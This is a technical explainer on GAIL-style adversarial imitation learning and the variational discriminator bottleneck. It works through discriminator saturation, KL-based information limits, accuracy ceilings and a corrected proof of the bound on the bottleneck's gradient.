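# Information bottlenecks on learned reward discriminators

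## Why a reward classifier can be too accurate

In imitation learning, an agent learns a skill from recordings of an expert. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, use the term whether the recordings include the expert's actions or only the situations it passed through; the expert may be a person or a program. In the adversarial version, a classifier called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's. Its output serves as the agent's reward, so the agent gets a higher reward for behaviour that the classifier attributes to the expert.

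An information bottleneck limits how much of its input a discriminator, the classifier that supplies the reward, can use. Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* to address saturation, which happens when the classifier separates expert and agent almost perfectly. A saturated classifier gives nearly the same reward to everything the agent does, so the agent can't tell a decent attempt from a clumsy one.

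### From classifier to reward

Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to imitate, trains a network to output the expert's action in each recorded situation. A small mistake takes the agent into a situation that no recording covers, where it makes further mistakes, and the errors compound. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) instead lets the agent practise in the environment and rewards it for matching the expert's mix of situations and actions. Most later adversarial imitation methods descend from GAIL.

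GAIL has two networks. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action a in a state s. The discriminator D takes a state and an action and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the pair came from the expert. Its training minimises this loss, with natural logarithms:

```
loss = average of −log D(s, a)        over the expert's pairs
     + average of −log(1 − D(s, a))   over the agent's pairs
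```

Confident correct answers cost almost nothing. An expert pair adds 0.01 to its average if D is 0.99, and 0.69 if D is 0.5. The agent's reward for a pair is

```
r = −log(1 − D(s, a))
```

which lies near 0 where D is near 0, equals 0.69 at D = 0.5, and grows without bound as D approaches 1. Ho and Ermon labelled the data the other way round, with D high for the agent, and had the policy minimise the cost log D. Swapping the labels turns that cost into the reward above, which is the form that Peng and colleagues use.

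Training alternates between the two networks. The current policy acts in the environment and produces a batch of trajectories. The discriminator takes a gradient step on its loss, which compares this batch with the expert's recordings. The policy then takes a step under the updated reward, which makes actions that lead to higher expected reward more likely (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025). Because the estimate of the right direction is noisy, Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation for the policy step, which limits how far the policy can move at once.

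It helps to know what the discriminator is heading for. Write p_E for how often the expert produces a given pair and p_A for how often the agent does. The best possible discriminator outputs p_E / (p_E + p_A), and putting that into the reward formula gives

```
r = log(1 + p_E / p_A)
```

An agent that matches the expert exactly therefore gets D = 0.5 and a reward of 0.69 everywhere. That reward is also flat, but this is harmless because the agent has nothing left to learn. A flat reward is harmful when p_E is zero for everything the agent does, because every reward is then log 1 = 0 while the agent still has to learn the expert's behavior.

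GAIL did not have this problem on every task. On Ho and Ermon's larger simulated-physics tasks, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, and on a simulated humanoid it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried. The risk of saturation depends on how easily the classifier can tell the policy's behavior from the expert's.

### Why a perfect discriminator is often available

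The mathematical analysis of this problem comes from work on image generation. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), on which GAIL's structure is based, a generator turns random numbers into images while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Researchers had theoretical reasons to train the discriminator as close to its optimum as possible before each generator update, but in practice the generator's updates got worse as the discriminator got better.

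Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) explained why a classifier can be too accurate in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*. The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs it can produce. If the supports of the real and generated data are closed, bounded and do not touch, a positive minimum distance separates them. Widening each support by a third of that distance still leaves a gap between the two regions. A smooth function can therefore equal 1 throughout one region and 0 throughout the other, changing only in the gap. This function is a perfect discriminator, and its slope is zero at every real or generated input.

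Arjovsky and Bottou proved a similar result for supports that overlap, provided they are lower-dimensional surfaces in the input space that do not line up exactly. Two curves drawn on a sheet of paper may cross, but they normally cross at isolated points, and a random sample has zero probability of landing on one. A perfect discriminator with zero slope almost everywhere still exists. A typical generator's outputs lie on such a surface, because it makes images with many pixels from a much shorter list of random numbers. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, the measure of distance that both GANs and GAIL implicitly minimise, stays at its maximum however close the two surfaces are.

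No real discriminator is perfect, so Arjovsky and Bottou also bounded the generator's gradient when the discriminator is nearly perfect. If a discriminator differs from the perfect one by less than ε, counting both its value and its slope, the gradient is smaller than M·ε/(1 − ε), where M measures how strongly the generated images respond to the generator's parameters. This bound approaches zero as ε does. To test this, they trained an image generator for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze it, and trained a new discriminator against it. The discriminator's accuracy went to 1, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, and within 4,000 steps the generator's gradient had shrunk by as much as five orders of magnitude.

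The generator in that experiment was trained to minimize log(1 − D), and GAIL's reward is the negative of that expression. Expert data is also easy for a discriminator to separate in imitation learning. It is often a handful of recordings, a finite set of points that a flexible network can separate from nearly anything else. Rich inputs such as camera images contain many differences the network can use, including some that have nothing to do with the task.

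Arjovsky and Bottou proposed adding random noise to the discriminator's inputs, which spreads out the two distributions until they overlap. This is called instance noise, and some researchers add the noise at a hidden layer instead. Another common remedy is the gradient penalty, a term in the discriminator's loss that penalizes steep changes in its output as the input changes.

### What a generator needs and what a policy needs

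Peng and colleagues wrote of keeping the discriminator's gradients "informative", for image generation and imitation alike. The word covers two different things.

An image generator learns by differentiating through the discriminator. The chain rule multiplies the discriminator's slope at a generated image by how much that image changes when a generator parameter changes. If the slope is zero, the generator's gradient is also zero, however many images are sampled.

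A reinforcement-learning policy usually cannot do this, because its actions affect later states through the environment, and the algorithm has no derivative of the environment. In Ho and Ermon's formula for the policy's update, each action's probability moves in proportion to the total cost that followed the action. The formula uses the values of D but not the slope of D with respect to its input. The policy therefore needs a reward that differs between its better and its worse behaviour.

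A discriminator can give a policy's attempts different values even if its gradient is zero at each of them. If it is shaped like a staircase, flat on every step, a generator learns nothing from it, but a policy whose attempts land on different steps learns well. A discriminator can also slope steeply in the gap between expert and agent, where the agent never goes, and be flat across all the agent's attempts. Arjovsky and Bottou's construction is bad for both kinds of learner because their perfect discriminator equals 0 over the agent's entire support. It harms a policy because every attempt gets the same value.

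Their notion of accuracy is also stricter than the usual one, which counts whether D falls on the correct side of 0.5. A discriminator that scores three of the agent's attempts at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 classifies all three correctly, and the resulting rewards of 0.11, 0.22 and 0.36 still rank them. High accuracy is therefore a warning sign, and the quantity to check is how much the rewards differ.

An invented example shows how much the scores need to differ. An agent makes attempts A, B and C, each better than the one before. A saturated discriminator scores them 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0003, while an unsaturated one scores them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Many algorithms convert the raw reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. This example uses the version in *TAD* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), which adds a millionth to the divisor so that it can never be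 zero. The last column repeats the calculation after adding small random disturbances to the scores (+0.04 for A, −0.03 for B, −0.01 for C), which could come from chance events in the environment or drift in the discriminator.

| Discriminator | Attempt | D | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated | A (worst) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | −0.99 | +1.11 |
| Saturated | B | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.00 | −0.83 |
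| Saturated | C (best) | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | +0.99 | −0.28 |
| Unsaturated | A (worst) | 0.3 | 0.357 | −0.97 | −0.84 |
| Unsaturated | B | 0.4 | 0.511 | −0.06 | −0.27 |
| Unsaturated | C (best) | 0.5 | 0.693 | +1.03 | +1.11 |

Without noise, normalisation fully corrects the saturated reward, because the division scales differences of a ten-thousandth up to full size. With noise, the same division amplifies the noise and the worst attempt ranks first, while the unsaturated reward keeps the right order. Even without noise, the correction would fail if the three scores were another ten thousand times smaller, because the millionth added to the divisor would dominate it and the advantages would shrink to about a hundredth.

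The example assumes that the saturated discriminator puts the tiny scores in the right order, but training does little to ensure this. The three attempts together add only 0.0006 to the sum of log losses, so ranking them correctly would barely reduce it. Some systems use a different reward formula, log D − log(1 − D), which turns the saturated scores into −9.2, −8.5 and −8.1. This widens the gaps between the scores but keeps their order, even if it is wrong. The choice of formula still matters a little. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) criticises GAIL's formula for giving high rewards even to behaviour typical of near-random policies, and suggests that this makes the reward noisier.

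Two recent robot experiments show how hard it is to attribute a failure to saturation. Zhu and Wang trained a seven-billion-parameter robot policy on a simulated pick-and-place task, with a stronger policy as the expert. With GAIL's reward and a hundred discriminator updates per step, the discriminator's accuracy neared 0.998 within a few steps, and the policy ended at 25.4% success, against 26.2% before training. Saturation could explain this, but success was still about 26% when they weakened the discriminator's training and its accuracy stayed between 0.7 and 0.8. A later recipe with a different input and reward also stayed at 26.2%, but a run with the same discriminator recipe and a much higher learning rate for the policy reached 68.8%. The saturated run had also used a low learning rate, so saturation may have been only one of its problems. Zhu and Wang caution that the runs differ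 in several settings at once.

Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026), in *KlaskTron-IL*, found the opposite situation on a robotic version of Klask, a tabletop game in which magnets under the board move the players' pegs. Their GAIL discriminator was far from saturated, with an accuracy of 55–60%. When they varied only the distance between peg and ball, its output fell steadily as the distance grew, so it ranked the positions correctly. But the output moved only between 0.50 and 0.52, a reward difference of about 0.05 under GAIL's formula, and the correct ranking was not enough to keep the agent from settling into passive play near the centre. Sohm and colleagues do not claim that the narrow range caused this. Their expert moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second while the agent could command 1.0, so the discriminator might have been separating the two on speed alone, though its accuracy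 suggests that it was not doing so very well.

### Measuring what the classifier knows

Training a discriminator less is a crude way to weaken it. An information bottleneck does so more exactly, by limiting how much information passes from the input to the discriminator's decision.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution p lies from another, q:

```
KL[p ‖ q] = average of log(p / q) over samples from p
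```

It is zero if p and q are the same and positive otherwise, and it generally changes if you swap them. The unit is the bit with base-2 logarithms and the nat with natural logarithms. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, and it equals about 0.693 nats.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For an input X and a code Z it is

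```
I(X; Z) = average of log( p(x, z) / (p(x) p(z)) )
```

which is the KL divergence between how the two really occur together and how they would occur if they were unrelated. Take a pile of samples, half from the expert and half from the agent. A signal that always names the right source carries 1 bit about it. A signal that is right 90% of the time, with errors equally likely in both directions, carries 0.53 bits, and one that is right 75% of the time carries 0.19. Limiting information about the source therefore limits accuracy.

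The information bottleneck, which Tishby and colleagues proposed in 1999, uses mutual information to train a classifier that keeps only the information it needs to predict the label Y. An encoder turns the input X into a code Z, and the classifier receives only Z. Training maximises I(Z; Y), the mutual information between the code and the label, while keeping I(X; Z) under a limit I_c. An equivalent form maximises I(Z; Y) − β·I(X; Z), where β sets the penalty for each unit of information the code keeps about the input.

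The obstacle is p(z), the overall distribution of codes. Computing it means averaging the encoder's output over every possible input, which is normally out of reach for images or other rich data. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, got round it by putting a fixed distribution r(z), the prior, in its place. Average the KL divergence between the code for each input and this prior, and split the logarithm in two:

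```
average KL[p(z|x) ‖ r(z)]
   = average of log( p(z|x) / r(z) )
   = average of log( p(z|x) / p(z) )  +  average of log( p(z) / r(z) )
   = I(X; Z)  +  KL[p(z) ‖ r(z)]
   ≥ I(X; Z)
```

The last step holds because a KL divergence is never negative. Keeping the average KL to the prior below I_c therefore also keeps the mutual information below I_c, without computing p(z). The average KL exceeds the mutual information by KL[p(z) ‖ r(z)], the mismatch between the real codes and the prior, and this mismatch can account for all of the average KL.

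Alemi and colleagues used a Gaussian encoder, which outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each number in the code and then draws that number at random. The prior was a Gaussian with mean 0 and spread 1. For one such number the KL divergence in nats is

```
½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)
```

A mean of 1 with a spread of 1 gives a penalty of 0.5 nats. Narrowing the spread to 0.1 raises the penalty to 2.3 nats, because the code then identifies its input much more precisely. The bound can exceed the information the code carries. If the encoder gives every input a mean of 1 and a spread of 1, the code carries no information about the input, but the bound is still 0.5 nats.

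A similar substitution on the other term shows that a classifier's ordinary log loss gives a lower bound on I(Z; Y), up to a constant. The method minimises this loss plus β times the average KL. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, it cut the test error from 1.38% to 1.13% at β = 0.001. The best results came when the bound on the information was roughly 10 to 100 bits. The error rose sharply once β passed about 0.01, where the code carried less than log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, too little to tell ten digits apart.

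Alemi and colleagues wanted an accurate classifier, so for them that collapse marked the end of the useful range. Peng and colleagues used the same encoder, prior and bound to limit a classifier's accuracy.

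## How the variational discriminator bottleneck works

Peng and colleagues presented the variational discriminator bottleneck (VDB) at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2019. The VDB adds the noisy code and the information limit, I_c, from Alemi and colleagues' classifier to GAIL's discriminator. GAIL with this discriminator is called variational adversarial imitation learning, or VAIL.

### The encoder and the classifier

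The encoder's mean μ and spread σ for an input x determine the code z through a random draw:

```
z = μ(x) + σ(x) · ε        with ε drawn from a Gaussian of mean 0 and spread 1
```

Writing the draw this way is called the reparameterisation trick. All the randomness is in ε, which does not depend on the network's parameters, so backpropagation can pass through μ and σ as through any other layer. Alemi and colleagues pointed out that a single draw per input is enough, because the gradient it gives is correct on average.

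The spread σ has to stay positive, so Alemi and colleagues passed the raw output u through log(1 + eᵘ), which is always above zero. In the VAIL code of the public library tf2rl, the network outputs log σ and the code exponentiates it.

The classifier is as simple as a classifier can be. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the code and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

```
D(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·z + b)))
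```

The weights w and the offset b are learned along with the encoder. The encoder has to compute any complicated feature of the input before the noise is added. Peng and colleagues used codes of 128 numbers for their simulated humanoids and 32 for their mazes. In the maze networks, they inserted the layers for μ and σ just before the final layer, so an existing discriminator needs few changes.

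The prior is again a Gaussian with mean 0 and spread 1, and the information penalty for one input adds up the KL divergence over the K numbers in the code:

```
KL(x) = sum over k = 1 … K of  ½ (μ_k² + σ_k² − 1 − log σ_k²)
```

This sum is easy to get wrong in code. Averaging 128 numbers instead of adding them loosens a limit of 0.5 nats to 64 nats.

An encoder can make the noise harmless by shrinking σ or by moving the means so far apart that the noise no longer matters. The formula penalises the first through −log σ² and the second through μ². Without the penalty, noise does little to constrain a classifier. When Alemi and colleagues set β to zero, training drove σ towards zero and the network became nearly deterministic.

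### The loss and the penalty weight

The discriminator in VAIL judges states alone, which suits motion-capture recordings because they contain no actions. Its loss is

```
loss = average of −log D(z)          over the expert's states
     + average of −log(1 − D(z))     over the agent's states
     + β · ( average of KL(s) over an equal mix of both  −  I_c )
```

The first two lines are GAIL's loss with the code in place of the raw input. The average in the third line is over an equal mixture of expert and agent samples, which Peng and colleagues get by putting equal numbers of each into every batch.

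The KL penalty has to be averaged over both the expert's states and the agent's states. If it covered only the expert's states, the encoder could map every expert state to the prior and every agent state to a distribution with a mean of 50. The classifier would then separate the two perfectly, even though the measured KL would be zero.

Because I_c limits an average, some inputs can far exceed it. If 5% of the states in the mix have codes of 10 nats and the rest have codes of zero, the average is 0.5 nats. The discriminator can then classify that 5% with high confidence. Peng and colleagues mention a stricter version, in which the largest violation determines the increase in β, but they found the average easier to optimise.

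Small differences in code also change what a given limit means. The VAIL loss in Unity's ML-Agents toolkit, in the version that Snyk displays, adds the expert's KL to the agent's instead of averaging them, so a limit of 0.5 there equals a limit of 0.25 in the loss above.

The right value of β is hard to know in advance, and it shifts during training as the agent's behaviour gets closer to the expert's. Peng and colleagues therefore fixed I_c and let β adjust itself after each discriminator step:

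```
β ← max( 0,  β + α_β · (average KL − I_c) )
```

If the code carries more information than the limit allows, β rises and later updates compress the code more strongly. If the code is under the limit, β falls, and at zero the information penalty disappears from the loss. The step size α_β was 0.00001 in the humanoid experiments, so β would take 10,000 updates to rise by 0.1 if the code stayed one nat over the limit.

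This procedure is a form of dual gradient descent, a standard way of solving a problem with a constraint. It minimises the loss over the discriminator and maximises it over β, which cannot go below zero. A code that stayed above the limit would push β up indefinitely, so the procedure can converge only where the constraint holds. The textbook method fully minimises the loss over the discriminator before each change in β. Peng and colleagues took one gradient step instead, which was enough to enforce the limit in their runs.

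Raising β above 2 stops being useful, according to a short calculation that is not in the paper. The two classification terms add up to twice the average log loss over the mix. Each nat of information in the code can lower that average by at most one nat, so it lowers the classification loss by at most 2, while adding β to the penalty. Once β is above 2, the total loss is therefore lowest when the code carries no information. D is then 0.5 for every input, and every reward is 0.69. The automatic update gets out of this state because a KL of zero is below the limit, so β comes down again, but a fixed β has no such correction. Peng and colleagues compared fixed and automatic values on their simulated characters, and the automatic update gave the best results.

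### The training loop

Put together, VAIL runs as follows.

1. Choose I_c, α_β and a starting value for β. Initialise the policy, the encoder and the classifier, and load the expert's states.
2. Run the current policy in the environment and store the states it visits.
3. Take a batch with equal numbers of expert and agent states.
4. Pass each state through the encoder to get μ and σ, draw a fresh ε, and compute z and D(z).
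5. Compute the two classification terms, and the average KL over the whole batch.
6. Take one gradient step on the encoder and the classifier together, with β held fixed. The term −β·I_c is a constant here and has no effect on the step.
7. Update β from the average KL.
8. Pass the agent's states through the encoder again, this time without noise, and set the reward to r = −log(1 − D(μ(s))).
9. Update the policy on these rewards with a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and go back to step 2.

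The humanoid experiments used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for step 9. Like the trust-region method in GAIL, PPO discourages large changes to the policy in one update. The policy's objective does not include the information penalty. Steps 3 to 7 can repeat several times before each policy update. In the maze experiments, Peng and colleagues made 100 discriminator updates for each policy update.

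### What the limit does to the decision boundary

Peng and colleagues illustrated the effect by training discriminators to tell two Gaussian distributions apart and plotting the results for several values of the information limit, I_c. Without a bottleneck, the discriminator had a sharp boundary between the two clusters, and its output was flat over much of the remaining space. As they lowered I_c, the boundary spread into a gradual slope.

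Some numbers, invented for the purpose, show why the sharp version is a problem. Let the expert's inputs be single numbers spread around +4 and the agent's around −4, both with a spread of 1. The best possible discriminator is then

```
D(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−8x))
```

The discriminator's output climbs from 0.02 to 0.98 between x = −0.5 and x = 0.5, where there is hardly any data. About 98% of the agent's inputs are below −2, where the reward is about a ten-millionth or less.

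Instance noise, the fixed noise that Arjovsky and Bottou proposed, makes this slope gentle only if there is enough of it. Noise with a spread of 1 changes the 8 in the formula to a 4, and D is still only about a ten-millionth for an input at −4. A spread of 4 changes the 8 to about 0.47, which raises D to 0.13 for the same input. The right amount of noise depends on the distance between the two distributions, which changes as the policy learns.

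The encoder reduces the effect of this distance. The penalty on μ² and on small σ keeps the codes, on average, close to the same prior, so they overlap however far apart the inputs are. Peng and colleagues describe the method as an adaptive version of instance noise that adds noise to a learned code instead of the raw input.

### How accurate the classifier can still be

The encoder receives the state without its label, so the code cannot carry more information about the label than it carries about the state. If half the states come from each source, the label carries 1 bit of information. Limiting the code to 0.5 nats (0.72 bits) of information about the state therefore leaves at least 0.28 bits of uncertainty about the label once the classifier has the code.

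Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, turns leftover uncertainty into a minimum error rate. For two equally common labels it is

```
h(e) ≥ 1 − (limit in bits)        where  h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)
```

and e is the error rate. With 0.28 on the right-hand side, e is at least 4.8%. No classifier that reads sampled codes under this limit can be right more than about 95% of the time. This figure and the others in the rest of this example are worked out from the formulas and are not results from the paper.

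A Gaussian code does somewhat worse than the ceiling. Suppose the code z is a single number, and the encoder gives every expert state a mean of +m and every agent state a mean of −m, both with a variance of 1. The KL for each state is m²/2, so a limit of 0.5 nats allows m = 1. The best classifier picks the expert whenever z is positive. It is wrong only when the noise moves z across zero, so it is right 84% of the time.

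This code does not make the best use of its half nat. Its true information about the state is only about 0.34 nats, and the other 0.16 is the mismatch between the real mix of codes and the prior. A smaller variance v does better, even though the means must then move closer together. The limit requires

```
½ (m² + v − 1 − log v) = 0.5        so        m² = 2 − v + log v
```

and accuracy depends only on m²/v, the squared distance from zero relative to the noise. That ratio is largest at v = 1/e, or 0.37, where m is 0.80 and accuracy is about 90%.

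Longer codes don't raise this figure if they have the same shape, with opposite means for the expert and the agent and the same variances for both. If the encoder spreads the half nat evenly over 128 numbers, accuracy falls back to 84%. Any information in the code about which expert state it came from, rather than whether it came from the expert or the agent, uses up the limit without helping the classifier. In the humanoid experiments, which used this limit, measured accuracy settled at about 80%.

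For any limit I_c, the same calculation gives a best variance of exp(−2·I_c) and a ratio m²/v of exp(2·I_c) − 1. The last two columns of this table give the reward at the mean code of each source.

| Limit (nats) | Limit (bits) | Fano ceiling | Best accuracy, Gaussian code | Reward, expert's mean | Reward, agent's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 65.7% | 62.7% | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 72.0% | 68.1% | 0.94 | 0.50 |
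| 0.5 | 0.72 | 95.2% | 90.5% | 3.47 | 0.03 |
| 0.693 | 1.00 | 100% | 95.8% | 6.00 | 0.002 |
| 1.0 | 1.44 | 100% | 99.4% | 12.78 | 0.000003 |

Peng and colleagues state the threshold differently. They argue that a two-way classification needs 1 bit, so choosing I_c < 1 stops the discriminator from separating the two distributions perfectly. The premise is correct, but their formula for the KL uses natural logarithms, so I_c is measured in nats and the threshold should be 0.693. A limit of 0.8 nats, for example, allows 1.15 bits, so their argument doesn't rule out a perfect classifier at that limit.

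The slip did not affect their experiments, because every limit they report is between 0.05 and 0.5, but it could mislead someone who takes "below 1" as a rule for choosing I_c. Based on the table, the threshold also seems a poor target even in the right units. At exactly 1 bit, the Gaussian code still gets 4% of cases wrong, but the reward at the agent's mean has already dropped to 0.002.

### Why the policy's reward has no noise

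These accuracies are all for sampled codes, which the classifier receives in training. The reward in step 8 uses the encoder's mean instead. Averaging the reward over many draws of z would be more exact, but Peng and colleagues found that one evaluation at the mean was good enough for their tasks. The tf2rl code also uses the mean, but its reward is log D instead of −log(1 − D). Alemi and colleagues had tried both a single draw and an average over twelve draws for their classifier's predictions, and averaging helped for moderate values of β.

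Take the code with m = 1 and a variance of 1 again. Its best classifier is

```
D(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2z))
```

which gives 0.88 at the expert's mean and 0.12 at the agent's. The rewards are about 2.13 and 0.13. Averaging over the noise would give 2.36 and 0.36, so both rewards go up by the same amount and the gap stays at 2. With a single noisy draw for each state, an agent state would outscore an expert state about 8% of the time. Using the mean removes that randomness from the policy's reward.

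It also means that the accuracy ceiling does not apply to the reward. Every expert state in the example has its mean at +1 and every agent state has its mean at −1, so the discriminator classifies 100% of them correctly from the means, compared with 84% from sampled codes. The limit restrains how confident the classifier becomes, because during training it had to allow for noise that could move a code across the boundary.

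Lower confidence matters because it changes how steeply the reward rises with the classifier's log-odds. If t = w·z + b is the log-odds, the reward is log(1 + eᵗ), and its slope with respect to t is D. A small increase in t therefore raises the reward by about 0.0001 times that increase when D is 0.0001, and by about 0.12 times when D is 0.12.

Suppose an agent makes three attempts, each better than the last, and the encoder places their means at −1.2, −0.9 and −0.6, with the expert at +1. The table compares two discriminators with these means. One has a noise spread of 0.1, a KL of about 2.3 nats and log-odds of 200z. The other has a spread of 1 and an average KL just under 0.5 nats, and it uses the classifier above.

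| Attempt | Mean code | Reward at 2.3 nats | D under the 0.5 limit | Reward under the 0.5 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | −1.2 | about 10⁻¹⁰⁴ | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Middle | −0.9 | about 10⁻⁷⁸ | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Best | −0.6 | about 10⁻⁵² | 0.23 | 0.26 |

Both discriminators rank the attempts correctly. But ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds all three rewards in the third column to zero, so the policy can't learn from that ranking. With the information limit, the best attempt gets about three times the reward of the worst.

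The example assumes that the encoder places better attempts closer to the expert, but no term in the loss requires this. In the 84% example, the encoder gave every agent state the same mean of −1. That code also satisfies the limit, and it gives the policy a reward of 0.13 whatever it does.

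## Whether a tight information limit guarantees a useful gradient

A discriminator can satisfy its information limit and still give the agent the same reward for everything it does. Peng and colleagues argue that a tight limit keeps the discriminator's gradient from vanishing. They support this with Theorem A.1 in their appendix, which extends a result of Arjovsky and Bottou from noise on the raw input to noise on a learned code. The proof holds once a sign is corrected, but it puts a lower bound on only one factor of the gradient, and another factor can be zero.

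### The theorem

The theorem is about a generator g that turns random numbers u into an input y = g(u) and learns by differentiating through the discriminator. It makes three assumptions:

- The KL divergence between the code and the prior is at most I_c for every input, not just on average.
- The encoder adds noise of the same spread σ to every input.
- The classifier is the best possible one for the codes it receives, D*(z) = p_E(z) / (p_E(z) + p_A(z)). Here p_E(z) is the density of codes from expert data, and p_A(z) is the density of codes from generated data.

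Write p(z|x) for the density of code z when the input is x. The gradient with respect to the generator's parameters is then

```
∇ average of log(1 − D*(μ(y)))

  = average over generated y of
      A(y) · average over expert x of     p(μ(y)|x) · ∇‖μ(y) − μ(x)‖²
    − B(y) · average over generated x of  p(μ(y)|x) · ∇‖μ(y) − μ(x)‖²

with   A(y) = 1 / ( 2σ² (p_E + p_A) )     and     B(y) = A(y) · p_E / p_A
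```

where p_E and p_A are taken at the code μ(y). The generator minimises log(1 − D*), so it moves against this gradient. The first term pulls the mean code of each generated input towards the codes of expert data, and the second pushes it away from the codes of other generated data.

The density p(μ(y)|x) weights each of these directions. With noise of fixed size on the raw input, this weight can be arbitrarily small if the generated data lie far from the expert's, and the gradient vanishes with it. Under the information limit I_c, the theorem gives p(μ(y)|x) > C(I_c), where C(I_c) is positive and rises towards a positive constant as I_c shrinks to zero.

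### How the proof works

The limit first restricts how far a mean code can lie from the origin. With the same σ for all K numbers in the code, the KL formula gives

```
½ ( ‖μ‖² + K(σ² − 1 − log σ²) ) ≤ I_c

so    ‖μ‖² ≤ 2·I_c − K(σ² − 1 − log σ²) ≤ 2·I_c
```

At a limit of 0.5 nats, every mean code therefore lies within 1 of the origin, and no two are more than 2 apart. In general, the squared distance between two mean codes is at most four times the bound on ‖μ‖².

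The log of a Gaussian density falls with squared distance divided by 2σ². Writing t for 1/σ², the bound on the distance becomes

```
‖μ(y) − μ(x)‖² / 2σ²  ≤  4·I_c·t − 2K(1 − t + t log t)
```

The bracket on the right is never negative, because for positive t the function t log t − t + 1 has slope log t and so reaches its minimum, zero, at t = 1. Dropping the bracket therefore only loosens the bound.

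The published proof has a minus sign in front of t log t at this point. It then relies on the inequality −t − t log t ≥ −1, which is false at t = 2, for example, where the left side is −3.4. With the sign corrected, the next line of the proof follows as printed:

```
log p(μ(y)|x) ≥ −4·I_c/σ² − (K/2) log σ² − (K/2) log 2π
```

The KL limit also keeps σ² between exp(−2·I_c/K − 1) and 4·I_c/K + 2. Substituting the lower value in the first term and the upper value in the second gives the constant:

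```
C(I_c) = exp( −4·I_c·exp(2·I_c/K + 1) − (K/2) log(4·I_c/K + 2) − (K/2) log 2π )
```

### What the constant is worth

With the humanoid settings (a code of 128 numbers and a limit of 0.5 nats), C(I_c) is about 10⁻⁷³. A value this small isn't necessarily useless, because C(I_c) is a density in 128 dimensions, where typical densities are tiny and even the prior peaks at about 10⁻⁵¹.

The factor A(y) divides by densities of the same kind, so the ratio matters more than the raw constant. Both p_E and p_A are averages of Gaussians with the same spread, and neither can exceed the peak of one such Gaussian. Dividing the weight by their sum and choosing the least favourable σ gives a bound that is not in the paper:

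```
p(μ(y)|x) / (p_E + p_A)  ≥  ½ · exp( −2K(exp(2·I_c/K) − 1) )
```

The proof gives a usable lower bound on the weight. The bound is 0.067 for the humanoid settings. With long codes it is close to ½·exp(−4·I_c), so it rises towards ½ as the limit I_c tightens.

### When the limit is too tight

Peng and colleagues conclude from the bound on the weights that the gradient does not vanish. This doesn't follow, because each weight multiplies the gradient of a squared distance:

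```
∇‖μ(y) − μ(x)‖² = 2 · (μ(y) − μ(x)) · (change in μ(y) per change in the generator)
```

The first factor on the right shrinks with the limit. Two mean codes can be at most 2 apart at a limit of 0.5 nats, 0.63 apart at 0.05 and 0.2 apart at 0.005. At a limit of zero, every input has the same code, so the gradient is zero even though the bound on the weight is at its highest. In principle the encoder could compensate by changing steeply over a short stretch of inputs, but the total change in its code must still stay within the shrinking range.

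A small example shows both ends of the scale. The expert's input is +1, the agent's is −1, and the encoder multiplies the input by a constant and adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. The limit then fixes the constant at √(2·I_c), and the best classifier has log-odds of 4·I_c·x for an input x. In the table, the weight is the ratio bounded above, the slope is how fast the reward rises as the agent's input increases from −1, and the last column is how much more reward an attempt at −0.5 earns than one at −1.

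| Limit (nats) | Weight | Slope of the reward | Extra reward at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 0.05 | 0.450 | 0.090 | 0.046 |
| 0.3 | 0.231 | 0.278 | 0.174 |
| 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.238 | 0.186 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.072 | 0.109 |
| 2 | 0.0003 | 0.003 | 0.018 |

The slope equals the weight times 4·I_c, so it is small when the limit is very loose or very tight. A loose limit leaves the weight close to zero, which is the problem the theorem addresses. With a tight limit, the weight is near its maximum, but the codes are so close together that the slope is still small. The slope is largest here at a limit of about 0.32 nats, although that figure depends on the encoder and the data.

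Normalising such small differences would amplify noise, as it does for a saturated discriminator. Consistent with this, Peng and colleagues found that large fixed values of β sped up early learning but led to worse final performance.

### A zero gradient inside the limit

The gradient can also vanish at a moderate limit. This happens with the earlier code that gives every expert state a mean of +1 and every agent state a mean of −1, with a spread of 1. The code carries 0.5 nats for each state, its noise doesn't depend on the input, and it has a simple optimal classifier, so it meets every assumption of the theorem. The weight on the expert direction is 0.119, but a small change to a generated input leaves its mean code at −1, so the last factor in the formula is zero and the generator gets no gradient.

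This is the same problem as Arjovsky and Bottou's flat discriminator, except that the flat part is in the encoder. It occurs only if there is a gap between the expert's inputs and the agent's, so that μ can change from −1 to +1 where there is no data.

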